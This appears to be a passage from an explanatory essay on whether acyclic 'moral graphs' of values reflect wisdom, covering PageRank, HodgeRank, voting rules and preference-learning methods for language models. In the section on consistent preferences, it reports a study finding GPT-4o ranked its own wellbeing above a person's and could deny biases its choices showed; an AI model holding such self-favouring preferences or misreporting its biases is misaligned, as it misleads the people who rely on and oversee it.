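
1. If every arrow runs from a card with a lower score on some scale to a card with a higher score, the score rises with each step along a path.
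2. A path that led back to its starting card would have to give that card a higher score than itself, so the graph has no cycles.

Raters who consistently follow any single scale will produce an acyclic graph, even if that scale is the length of the cards or the alphabetical order of their titles. Reversing every arrow in an acyclic graph also leaves it acyclic, so counting cycles cannot distinguish raters who always choose the wiser value from raters who always choose the more foolish one.

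Any acyclic graph fits at least one scale, and usually many, because its values can be numbered so that every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one. Four values can be ordered in 24 ways, and two arrows joining separate pairs still allow six of those orders. A graph as sparse as the trial's allows far more, so the same arrows may fit wisdom and several other scales equally well.

A single scale can also combine several concerns. A rater who scores each card out of ten for truth, comfort and independence, then adds the scores, will never produce a cycle. So the absence of cycles doesn't show that raters considered only one thing.

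### Six explanations for one upgrade

The trial's best-known upgrade, from discipline to curiosity, fits wisdom and at least five other scales.

| Scale | Why curiosity might rank above discipline |
|---|---|
| Wisdom | Curiosity leads to the achievement that discipline was meant to bring, and does so more reliably |
| Generality | Curiosity applies to hobbies, friendships and school, while discipline mostly concerns tasks |
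| Polish of wording | One card looks for moments when someone's eyes light up, the other for "strategies for instilling discipline" |
| Popularity | Few people object to making a child curious, while many dislike strictness |
| Tolerant or therapeutic tone | Curiosity follows the child's own interests and makes no demands |
| The story-writing model's ranking | GPT-4 may rank curiosity higher, and it wrote the story in that direction |

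The Meaning Alignment Institute anticipated the problem of generality. It wanted arrows to lead to more "comprehensive" values, not more "general" ones, and expected the cards to be about equally detailed because they all came from the same interview process. The distinction makes sense, since "Do what is best for the person" is very general but gives an adviser no guidance, whereas a comprehensive card would explain when to be frank and when to listen. But the moral graph's definition of "wiser" may blur the distinction, because someone who sets out to do what is best can always claim to need no other value.

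Tone is another plausible explanation for the ordering, because GPT-4 drafted the cards. The participant who called abortion murder got a card that mentions "feelings of loyalty and blessing", which is much gentler than anything in that participant's first message. If the chatbot softened some values more than others, raters may have favored the cards with gentler wording.

GPT-4's own ranking alone could explain the order, as it would in the extreme case where raters say yes to every story. It could also explain the other scales, if GPT-4 tends to rank general, well-worded and tolerant values highly.

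### The evidence for wisdom

Three findings from the trial suggest that raters were tracking something deeper than style. Each excludes some explanations that a count of cycles cannot.

The first is agreement across party lines. The Meaning Alignment Institute searched its data for cases where Republicans and Democrats agreed that a third value was wiser, and reports many. This counts against a partisan scale, because Republicans and Democrats would then have drawn their arrows towards different values.

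But a search for examples will find some even if agreement is weak. If the sample had 150 Republicans and 150 Democrats, they would form 22,500 mixed pairs, and a match in one pair out of a thousand would produce about 22 examples. Comparing how often each party said yes to each story would be more informative. If both parties accepted and rejected the same stories, they would have shared a standard, and a general habit of saying yes could not explain the pattern. The standard could still be polish or tone, since Republicans and Democrats can both recognise a well-written card.

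People also endorsed moves away from their own value, which counts against favouritism. Raters who ranked values by how closely they resembled their own would have rejected every such move. Klingefjord and colleagues found that 89% of participants approved of their value's position, which they think implies that people can evaluate moral reasoning by a system stronger than themselves. That conclusion assumes the participants were responding to the reasoning, but they knew which value others had voted wiser, so some may have deferred to the majority.

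The third finding compares the ranking with something outside the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues used a language model to find 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. These conversations covered 20 values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them, or about 13 conversations. As the researchers added more votes to the graph, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. If people with relevant experience tend to hold wiser values, a graph ordered by wisdom should show this rise. The difference between the two rankings also suggests that the graph does more than count supporters.

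However, the result concerns one value, and about half the values would rise even in a meaningless ranking. The paper does not report how the other 19 fared. It also does not say how common "Informed Autonomy" was among participants without this experience, so the value may have been popular with everyone. GPT-4 also seems likely to favour respect for autonomy.

One of the trial's examples suggests the opposite. The participant behind "Religious Adherence" said she once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She seems to count as an expert under the same definition, yet other participants judged a different value wiser than hers. A fairer test would follow all 20 values and compare them with values from randomly chosen conversations about the same question. If the values of experienced participants rose more often, the graph would reflect something people learn from experience.

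### Consistent preferences that few people would endorse

Language models are a useful comparison because researchers can ask them thousands of questions and look at what their rankings contain. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They estimated how often a model's choices among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest, compared with 25% for choices made by coin flip.

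Many of the preferences were hard to defend. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and they ranked the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly. They also found, more reassuringly, that larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force.

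The larger models also agreed with one another more than the smaller ones did, probably because they had learned from much of the same text. A group of these models would therefore provide the usual evidence for a moral graph, with many judges, broad agreement and few cycles, but its ranking could still contain values that most people reject. Human raters share sources too, and in the trial they read stories by the same author. Replacing GPT-4 with another large model might not provide an independent check, since the two could rank values similarly.

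Despite the rankings' consistency, Mazeika and colleagues proposed replacing them with the preferences of a citizens' assembly, and trained a small Llama model to match one assembly's preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The assembly was simulated by a language model playing citizens with profiles from US census data, so it is unclear how far real citizens would endorse the result.

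Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) later questioned how consistent the models were. In *Incoherent Values?*, they started from the same list of outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 of these sets and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, and should choose A at least as often each time A improves.

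The models recognised the better of two versions 97% of the time on average when they saw them side by side. But when they compared the versions with the unrelated outcomes, their choices followed the ladder without reversal only about 60% of the time. Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 scored 41%, while its smaller "mini" version scored 54%. Letting these two models reason before answering raised their scores to 59% and 74%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's.

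This test is much stricter than counting cycles. A model that chooses A 19 times out of 20 and an improved A 18 times fails, although it strongly prefers both to the alternative. The 60% therefore does not contradict the 1%, but it does show that finding few cycles among one set of options is weak evidence of how a judge will treat slightly different ones. The scores were lowest for religion and personal freedom, which both matter in the trial's question about abortion.

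*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, by Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), applies another strict test to six models' numerical judgments, such as how much a traveller would pay for a particular flight. It finds large inconsistencies that no single set of underlying values can explain. Numbers can be inconsistent in this way even when the order they imply has no cycles, so this result too is compatible with a low cycle count.

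### An order created by averaging

A pooled ranking can be orderly even when the judgments behind it are not. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations, such as causing physical harm and being disloyal, was worse. They used six sets of examples that differed in severity and presented each in two orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

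In 36 of the 60, the model's choices fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that it followed the ranking at least half the time on every pair. Only 8 met a 90% threshold. Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of intransitive choices, in 26 of 30 cases.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people in an earlier study had done. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets, so the apparent agreement on a sensible moral hierarchy may be misleading.

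An invented example shows how averaging can do this. Suppose raters compare three cards in stories with two different wordings.

| Choice | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| C over A | 60% | 10% | 35% |

Under the first wording, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Under the second, the cycle runs the other way. Averaging the two gives a clear order that neither wording produced, with A first and C last. This is Condorcet's paradox in reverse, and it could happen in a moral graph that pools votes on several stories or from several groups. Researchers can check for it by building a separate graph from each wording or group.

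Wasson and colleagues conclude that a consistent ranking is necessary for weighing moral values but not sufficient, because a process without any moral content could also produce one. Their models had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may understate what they can do, but this does not affect the argument about consistent rankings.

A consistent ranking may also have little influence on behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94% of further choices on average. Each model was then told that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who did not know which outcome the model had been offered preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance.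 Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 77% of the time, so the models could produce better work. People may have a similar gap between the values they call wise in a story and the values they live by.

### An orderly ranking that rewarded length

Researchers often use language models to judge other models' answers, and they have measured how much a superficial scale can affect those judgments. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two models compare answers to a wide range of instructions. For the sets of three competitors they examined, GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%, close to the coin-flip rate. GPT-3.5-Turbo was often reacting to position, since swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its preferences on over 96% of instructions.

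Xu and colleagues then averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions to compare 20 models and found no cycles among them. This was an excellent result by the moral graph's standard, but the judge also favoured long answers. After a statistical adjustment for length, the correlation between its ranking and one based on human votes rose from 85% to 96%. The unadjusted ranking had no cycles either, so checking for cycles would not have revealed that length was distorting it.

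The size of the improvement should be read with some caution. The human ranking had already been adjusted for style, so removing length from the judge's ranking was bound to bring the two closer. The result still shows that researchers can estimate the effect of a superficial attribute and remove it, which nobody has done for a moral graph.

### Could more cycles mean better judgment?

If ranking by a superficial trait can remove every cycle, a graph with a few cycles may come from better judges than a graph with none. Suppose one rater always chooses the more polished card, and polish agrees with wisdom on 60% of pairs. Another tries to judge wisdom and has an independent 80% chance of getting each pair right.

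| Rater | Pairs judged correctly | Triples that are circular |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Always follows polish | 60% | 0% |
| Judges wisdom with some errors | 80% | 16% |

The best judge of the three has more cycles than the rater who looks only at the wording, so anyone who chose the rater with fewer cycles would get the worse judge.

Ignoring considerations is an easy way to be consistent. Many of the consistent students in May's experiment ranked the marriage partners by intelligence alone, so they didn't have to weigh it against looks and wealth. Removing a bad reason for a choice can also expose conflicts between better ones. When Xu and colleagues asked their judges to reason step by step, the judges became less sensitive to the order of the answers, but more of their preferences were non-transitive.

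*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) offers some support for the idea that cycles can come from several coherent points of view. Seven models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, one of which was choosing whom a driverless car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

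Chawla and colleagues tested whether random errors around one ranking could explain such patterns. Under that explanation, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In nearly every task, the models broke this rule too often for that explanation to hold. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted their choices better.

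In the driverless-car task, human answers fitted a mixture of about 2.6 rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's fitted one. Few people would conclude from this that Gemma is the better moral judge. But the human answers came from many people, so the rankings may belong to different people and need not reflect any one person weighing several considerations.

The same study shows why cycles are not in themselves a sign of depth. The models also compared the populations of US cities, a question with one correct order. It took nearly five rankings to explain the answers of one small model, OLMo 3 7B. The model had no competing values to balance, so it was probably mixing different bad guesses. And a person who gives several real considerations fixed weights will have no cycles. A cycle may therefore reflect careful attention to several things or confusion about one, and finding out which requires examining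 the reasons behind its arrows.

### Comparing wisdom with cheaper scales

Researchers can test the rival scales by asking new raters about the same pairs of cards. One group would say which card is better written, another which is more general, a third which more people would approve of, and a fourth which sounds gentler. The raters would not see the stories or the crowd's votes. Each group's answers would form a graph, and researchers would count how many of its arrows point the same way as in the moral graph.

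An unrelated scale would match about 50 of 100 arrows. If the arrows were independent, the chance of it matching more than 60 would be less than 2%. But arrows that share a card are not independent, so a better comparison would be to shuffle the scores among the cards many times and count the matches each time.

A high match with generality would not show that generality, rather than wisdom, orders the graph, because wiser values may also tend to be more general. The informative pairs are those on which the two scales disagree. Suppose generality and a separate measure of wisdom agree on the direction of 70 arrows and disagree on 30. If the crowd followed generality on 24 of those 30, that would be strong evidence for generality, since coin flips would match it on 24 or more less than once in a thousand times.

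A second test would try to predict the votes from attributes that a computer can measure. Zhou and Ackerman did something similar with their models' writing. They measured features such as length, reading level and the share of positive words, and checked which ones went with the judges' preferences. Telling a model to try hard made its incident reports about 66 words longer, for instance, and judges tended to prefer longer reports. For values cards, the simplest model would be

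P(yes) = σ(*b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + …),

where each *d* is the difference between the new card and the old one on some attribute, each *b* measures how much that attribute matters, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns the total into a probability. The constant *b*₀ measures how readily raters say yes when the cards are equal on every attribute. A value of 1.4 would mean that they accept about 80% of such stories.

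The data must include the stories raters rejected, because if GPT-4 proposed only moves up its own ranking, the raters' judgment would show only in which proposals they accepted. The researchers should also test their predictions on cards they did not use to fit the model, since otherwise the model could just learn which cards tend to win.

If a few superficial attributes predicted nearly all the votes, there would be little reason to credit wisdom for the order. If they predicted almost none, they would be poor explanations, though other explanations might remain. Researchers could also estimate how raters would have voted if the cards had been equally long and equally polished, as Xu and colleagues did for length. But adjusting for length could hide part of what makes a card wiser, since a card that explains how to balance honesty and kindness may need more words than a card about honesty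 alone.

An experiment avoids this problem by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could write a plain and a polished version of every card, check that both list the same considerations, and assign them to raters at random. If polishing a card often reversed an arrow, the graph would depend on wording. They could also use the ladders of Ajayi and colleagues to write versions of a card that consider progressively more relevant facts in the same style. Raters who track wisdom should favour the better-informed versions.

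Some of the cards should be foolish but attractive. A card called "Reassuring Harmony", for example, might tell advisers, in warm and fluent language, to agree with whatever a distressed person already believes. Raters would read a story about someone who switched to this card from a plainly worded one about telling people hard truths when they are ready. If most of them said the person had become wiser, tone and storytelling would be enough to produce an arrow.

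The separate measure of wisdom could come from people who have lived by both values in a pair. For the parenting question, researchers could recruit parents who moved from strict discipline to following their child's interests, and others who moved the opposite way. They would ask each parent, without showing them a story from GPT-4, what the change had taught them and whether they would make it again. Crowd arrows that matched these answers, even where polish, popularity and tone favored the other value, would be much better evidence for wisdom than a graph without cycles.

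## What should be done with a cycle once one is found?

The first step is to check whether the cycle is real, because the right response depends on what produced it. If a few stray votes produced it, the remedy is to collect more votes. If it came from mixing different situations, the remedy is to label them better. A choice between ranking the values anyway and leaving them unranked is necessary only if the cycle remains after these checks.

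### Checking votes, contexts and groups

Suppose each arrow in a cycle of three values has 12 votes out of 21. Even if those shares match the population's opinion exactly, three new panels of 21 people, one for each arrow, would reproduce the whole cycle only about 40% of the time. Panels of 101 would reproduce it about 80% of the time. When a cycle rests on narrow majorities, the graph's builders should therefore collect more votes before trying to resolve it.

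Rechecking only the arrows on cycles would make the graph look more orderly than it is. If raters answered at random, a second vote would break three out of four three-arrow cycles. Organisers who kept rechecking until no cycles remained would then have an orderly graph that recorded only random answers. They should also recheck a random sample of other arrows, and publish the number of cycles before and after.

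The organisers should next check whether the arrows come from different contexts, since separating the contexts would remove the cycle. A context label shared by all the arrows may still cover different situations, so a new panel should judge every arrow in one fully described situation. The organisers should also restore the original cards wherever the software merged them.

Finally, they can build a separate graph for each group of raters, such as Republicans and Democrats. If each group's graph has a clear order, the cycle comes from combining groups that disagree. If the same cycle appears in every group, disagreement between these groups doesn't explain it.

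Splitting 21 raters into two groups leaves about 10 votes per arrow in each, and a panel of 11 drawn from a group with a 60% majority gets the direction wrong about one time in four. Anyone who tries enough splits, by party, age, sex, region and religion, will also find one that removes the cycle by luck, so the organisers should choose the splits before they look at the votes.

### How much of the vote runs in a circle?

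A real cycle may be a small flaw in a clear ranking or the main pattern in the votes. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) proposed a way to tell the difference, now known as HodgeRank, which splits the votes into a part that fits a ranking and a part made up of cycles.

The method starts from margins. If 70% of raters find listening wiser than frank counsel and 30% find the opposite, the margin is 40 points. HodgeRank gives each value *i* a score *s*ᵢ so that differences between scores come as close as possible to the margins. It minimises

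Σ *w*ᵢⱼ(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢⱼ)²,

where *Y*ᵢⱼ is the margin by which *j* beats *i* and *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of people who compared them. Whatever the scores cannot explain is the circulating part.

For three values with equal numbers of votes, the calculation is short. In a perfect ranking, the margins round a cycle would add up to zero, because going once round returns to the starting score. In this example they add up to 90, which Jiang and colleagues call the curl. Dividing the curl equally among the three arrows gives the circulating part, and subtracting that from each margin leaves the part that fits a ranking.

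| Arrow | Support | Margin | Circulating part | Ranking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank counsel to listening | 70% | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Listening to independence | 70% | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Independence to frank counsel | 55% | 10 | 30 | −20 |

The last column gives frank counsel a score of 0, listening 10 and independence 20. Independence ranks first, but the ranking explains little of the vote. The cyclicity ratio (the sum of squared circulating parts divided by the sum of squared margins) is 2,700/3,300, or 82%.

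That figure should also be compared with what chance would produce. If coin flips set the directions of equally strong arrows, the expected ratio is the number of independent loops divided by the number of arrows. This is 1/3 for a triangle, so 82% is high. In a connected graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, such as the trial's might be, it is only 16%, because 85 scores can fit 100 margins closely even when the directions are random. A low ratio there would therefore be weak evidence of order.

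Jiang and colleagues tried the method on six films that Netflix customers had rated. Recording only which of two films each customer rated higher gave a ratio of 0.30, well below the coin-flip value of 0.67 for six items. Averaging the differences in stars gave 0.77, no better than chance. A third version gave 1.15, which their definition does not allow, so the ratios should be treated with some caution. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) reports that a variant of the method ranked all 17,770 films in the Netflix data from about 100 million ratings, so the method can be used on large datasets.

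The method can also show which parts of a ranking are unreliable. Among the six films, the order of *Witness* and *October Sky* was especially unreliable, because their scores were nearly equal and even a little circulation could reverse them. When circulation stays within small triangles of similar items, Jiang and colleagues suggest trusting the order of items far apart in the ranking but not of neighbours. This is less reassuring for a sparse moral graph, because it has few complete triangles and its circulation would mostly run through longer loops.

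HodgeRank also needs to know how many people favour each direction, and the ambiguous "no" answers in the trial do not show this.

### What PageRank does with a cycle

To find the winning values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages. It models a reader who moves from card to card. At each step, the reader follows a random arrow out of the current card with probability 0.85 (the damping factor). Otherwise, or if no arrow leads out, the reader jumps to a random card. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it in the long run.

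If every card has an arrow leading out, the score of card *v* is

PR(*v*) = 0.15/*N* + 0.85 × Σ PR(*u*)/*L*(*u*),

where *N* is the number of cards, the sum covers every card *u* with an arrow to *v*, and *L*(*u*) is the number of arrows leading out of *u*.

If we add a fourth card, "changing the subject", to the cycle about distress, with a single arrow from it to frank counsel, the new card scores 0.15/4, or 0.038, because no arrow leads to it. Solving the equations for the others gives 0.333 for frank counsel, 0.320 for listening and 0.310 for independence. Frank counsel ranks first only because the outside arrow enters the cycle there. If raters had compared changing the subject with listening instead, listening would have ranked first.

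A cycle also raises the scores of all its members, because the reader keeps going round it until a random jump. Suppose a context contains a cycle of three values with no arrows to or from other values, and a separate card that two others lead to and no card beats. Each value in the cycle scores 0.27, while the unbeaten card scores 0.11. The unbeaten card would need arrows from seven cards like those two, instead of just two, to overtake the values in the cycle. So leaving a cycle in the graph is a bad option if PageRank chooses the winner.

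### Deleting arrows

Removing arrows breaks the cycle, but the result depends on which arrows are removed. The next table shows the four cards' PageRank scores after different deletions.

| Arrows deleted | Frank counsel | Listening | Independence | Changing the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **0.333** | 0.320 | 0.310 | 0.038 |
| Independence to frank counsel | 0.215 | 0.299 | **0.370** | 0.116 |
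| Frank counsel to listening | **0.471** | 0.138 | 0.254 | 0.138 |
| Listening to independence | 0.338 | **0.412** | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| All three | **0.381** | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.206 |

Klingefjord and colleagues ignored all the arrows in the trial's one cycle, as in the last row. This avoids choosing arbitrarily among them, but frank counsel still wins because of the outside arrow. Ignoring the whole cycle also discards well-supported judgments along with doubtful ones. In the HodgeRank example, it would discard two 70% majorities because of one 55% majority.

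A more selective approach removes the arrows with the least support. Ranked pairs, a voting rule, accepts arrows from the largest margin to the smallest and rejects any that would close a cycle. Kemeny's rule picks the order that contradicts the fewest individual votes. Jiang and colleagues show that this amounts to deleting the set of arrows with the smallest total weight that breaks every cycle, which computer scientists call the minimum feedback arc set problem.

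Ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule both delete the weakest arrow of a single cycle, but they can disagree when cycles overlap. Suppose one cycle runs from A to B to C and back to A, and another runs from A to B to D and back to A. The shared arrow from A to B has a margin of 30, the arrows out of B have margins of 40, and the arrows back to A have margins of 20. Ranked pairs rejects both arrows back to A, which leaves A at the bottom. Kemeny's rule deletes only the shared arrow, because its margin of 30 is less than the combined margin of 40 for the two arrows back to A, and this puts A at the top.

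Kemeny's rule is also hard to compute. Eighty-five values have about 3 × 10¹²⁸ possible orders, and no known method is fast for every large graph. This would matter for a large graph with many overlapping cycles, but anyone could compare the few arrows of one small cycle by hand.

HodgeRank is much easier to compute, but it can choose a different winner again. If the margins in the distress example were 60, 20 and 10, deleting the weakest arrow would put independence first. HodgeRank would put listening first, because listening beats frank counsel by 60. Jiang and colleagues point out that Kemeny's rule always ranks a value first if it beats every other value, but a method based on total margins may not.

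All these rules assume that the judgment with the smallest margin is the one most likely to be wrong. With about 21 votes per arrow, sampling error alone makes that doubtful. If the true levels of support for three arrows are 70%, 70% and 55%, one of the 70% arrows would have the smallest margin about one time in four. A persuasive story can also give a poor judgment a large margin.

### Keeping the cycle as a tie

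Another option is to stop ranking the values on a cycle against one another. Computer scientists call a set of points a strongly connected component if arrows lead from each point to every other, directly or through intermediate points. Replacing each component with a single point always produces a graph with no cycles, and a computer can do this quickly even for very large graphs.

Voting theorists have a similar idea, the Smith set, which is the smallest group of options whose members all beat everything outside it. It works well when voters have compared every pair. In a graph with arrows on less than 3% of its pairs, hardly any value has been compared with most of the others, so components are more useful.

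Merging the cycle before running PageRank also prevents inflated scores. In the earlier example, the card with two supporters would then outrank the merged cycle.

Treating the values in a cycle as tied assumes that they have no real order, which can hide a lot of information if one arrow is wrong. A single mistaken arrow from the top of a ten-value chain to the bottom would make all ten tie. In Kendall and Babington Smith's data, the dog chose apple over meat, and that one choice is enough to make all six foods tie. Tying all the values in a component therefore works better for short cycles with solid majorities than for long cycles closed by one narrow majority.

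### Choosing by lottery

A lottery also keeps all three values as options, but it uses the margins to decide how often to choose each. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each pick a value, and the player with the wiser value wins points equal to the margin. In a cycle, a predictable player loses because another value beats whichever one they pick. The lottery therefore uses a set of probabilities that no opponent can beat on average. Ma and colleagues, who use this approach to compare AI systems, say social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery.

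For a cycle of three, the lottery gives each value a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. With margins of 40, 40 and 10, frank counsel and independence each get 4/9, and listening gets 1/9. Deleting the weakest arrow would instead rank frank counsel last. Frank counsel does well in the lottery because it beats independence and loses only to listening, the value least likely to be drawn.

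If one value beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it, so chance plays a role only when no value does. But the method needs a margin for every pair, and errors in the margins carry over to the probabilities. Ma and colleagues limit this effect by adding a penalty that makes the solution unique and more stable.

People may also object to letting chance decide what advice someone in distress receives. But the result can be used without drawing a value, as Ma and colleagues do by treating every option with a positive probability as a winner. In the distress example, this would again give a three-way tie, with probabilities showing how the values compare.

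### Finding a better value, or separating the groups

The remedy that best fits the purpose of a moral graph is to look for a new value that all sides find wiser. In the distress example, organisers could show the three cards to people who voted for different arrows and ask when each card is right. From their answers, organisers might get a card like the well-timed frankness described earlier. New raters should then compare it with each of the three old values. Acceptance should require separate endorsement from each group, since a large group could otherwise outvote the rest.

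All three comparisons matter because PageRank can fail to rank a balancing value first when only one arrow leads to it. Suppose raters have endorsed the move from independence to well-timed frankness but have not compared the new card with the other two values. The new card scores 0.21, behind independence at 0.31 and listening at 0.26, although no card beats it. If arrows lead to it from all three values, it ranks first with 0.38.

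The search may fail if the dispute is really about who gets their way. In such cases, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest using separate personalised models or another method, such as voting.

Separate models work best when each group has a clear ranking and cares mainly about the advice its own members receive. They may not be enough when someone also objects to the advice other people's models give. For example, the participant behind the "Religious Adherence" card told the chatbot that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would violate hers. Giving her a Christian model would not settle that objection.

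A vote can settle such a dispute for everyone, but it cannot identify a wisest value if the comparisons did not. The losing side may still accept the result if it considers the vote fair. The organisers should present the result as a decision about what the model will do.

### Training a model on circular preferences

Developers face a similar problem when they train chatbots on comparisons between answers. In the standard method, a reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the probability that raters prefer answer *y* to answer *z* is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ again turns the difference into a probability. Scores cannot form a cycle, so the reward model has to rank the answers even when the raters' preferences are circular.

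*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes pooled human judgments as "routinely intransitive", citing May and Tversky among others. That claim is too strong, given the doubts about both studies. A method that can represent cycles would still be useful where they occur.

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the score with the two-player game that defines the maximal lottery. The goal is a model whose answers raters would prefer at least half the time over those of any competing model. A language model already samples its answers at random, so it can mix several kinds of answers without an added mechanism.

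Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested a practical version of one such method, Direct Nash Optimization. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, another language model rated these and a stronger model's answer, and they trained the model on pairs with clearly different ratings. Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

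These large gains are not evidence that allowing for cycles helps. The theory uses comparisons between pairs of answers, but the practical version rates each answer separately, and ratings cannot form a cycle. In a separate set of runs, each of three changes, including removing the stronger model's answers, lowered results by 6 to 10 points, so much of the improvement may come from learning from a better model. GPT-4o was also both teacher and judge in the main runs, and each result comes from a single run.

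Tsai and colleagues also cite two earlier results on the same kind of test. SimPO, which relies on a single score, brought a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 44.7%. INPO, which uses pairwise preferences and can represent cycles, brought a similar model to 42.6%. The starting models differed, so these results do not show that SimPO is better, but they give no sign of a large benefit from representing cycles.

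Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Like HodgeRank, their preference model adds a circular part to a difference in scores. In the simplest case, each answer has a score and a position on a circle, and it gains an advantage over answers less than half a turn behind it. Three equally spaced answers with equal scores form a cycle. A fourth answer with a high enough score beats all three, as a balancing value should. Huang and colleagues prove that an earlier model with only the circular part cannot always represent such a winner.

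On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models judge answers, their model beat both the score-only model and the purely circular one. The improvement was 1.23% with Gemma-2B-it, a small language model. Chatbots trained with their model also did better than those trained with either alternative. The modest gain suggests that a ranking captures most of what this benchmark measures, though the circular part might help more on a benchmark about contested moral questions.

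Learning from circular preferences may also take more exploration. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard repeated training can try too few new answers. In theory, its losses while learning can grow exponentially as developers weaken the penalty for moving away from the original model. The paper proposes a method that avoids this growth by seeking out informative answers.

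### What happens to the disagreement

The remedies also differ in how much they reveal about the conflict that produced the cycle. The table uses the example with majorities of 70%, 70% and 55%.

| Remedy | Result | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all three arrows | The three values are unranked | Nothing, since the gap looks like a pair nobody voted on |
| Delete the weakest arrow | Independence first | Two majorities, but not the one against the winner |
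| HodgeRank | Independence first | The 82% that the ranking fails to explain |
| Merge the cycle | Three-way tie | That the values conflict, but not by how much |
| Lottery | 44%, 11% and 44% | A mixture that reflects the margins, but not who disagreed |
| Add a balancing value | The new value first | The whole cycle, if its arrows stay in the graph |
| Separate models | One ranking per group | Differences between groups, but not within them |
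| Vote | One winner | The vote totals, if the organisers publish them |

Training a model can hide disagreement in the same way. A score-only reward model would reduce this cycle to one ranking. A model trained with the game-based method might give different kinds of answers, but its users could not tell whether the differences came from a real conflict among raters or from ordinary variation.

Organisers can avoid most of this loss by keeping the full graph, with the votes for every arrow, and applying a remedy only when a model has to act. For a short cycle with solid majorities, treating the values as tied is the most honest default while they look for a balancing value. This also fits the trial, in which Klingefjord and colleagues leave the choice to the model's discretion when no third value could balance a conflict. A chatbot could then ask someone in distress whether they want to be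 listened to, given the facts or helped to make a plan.
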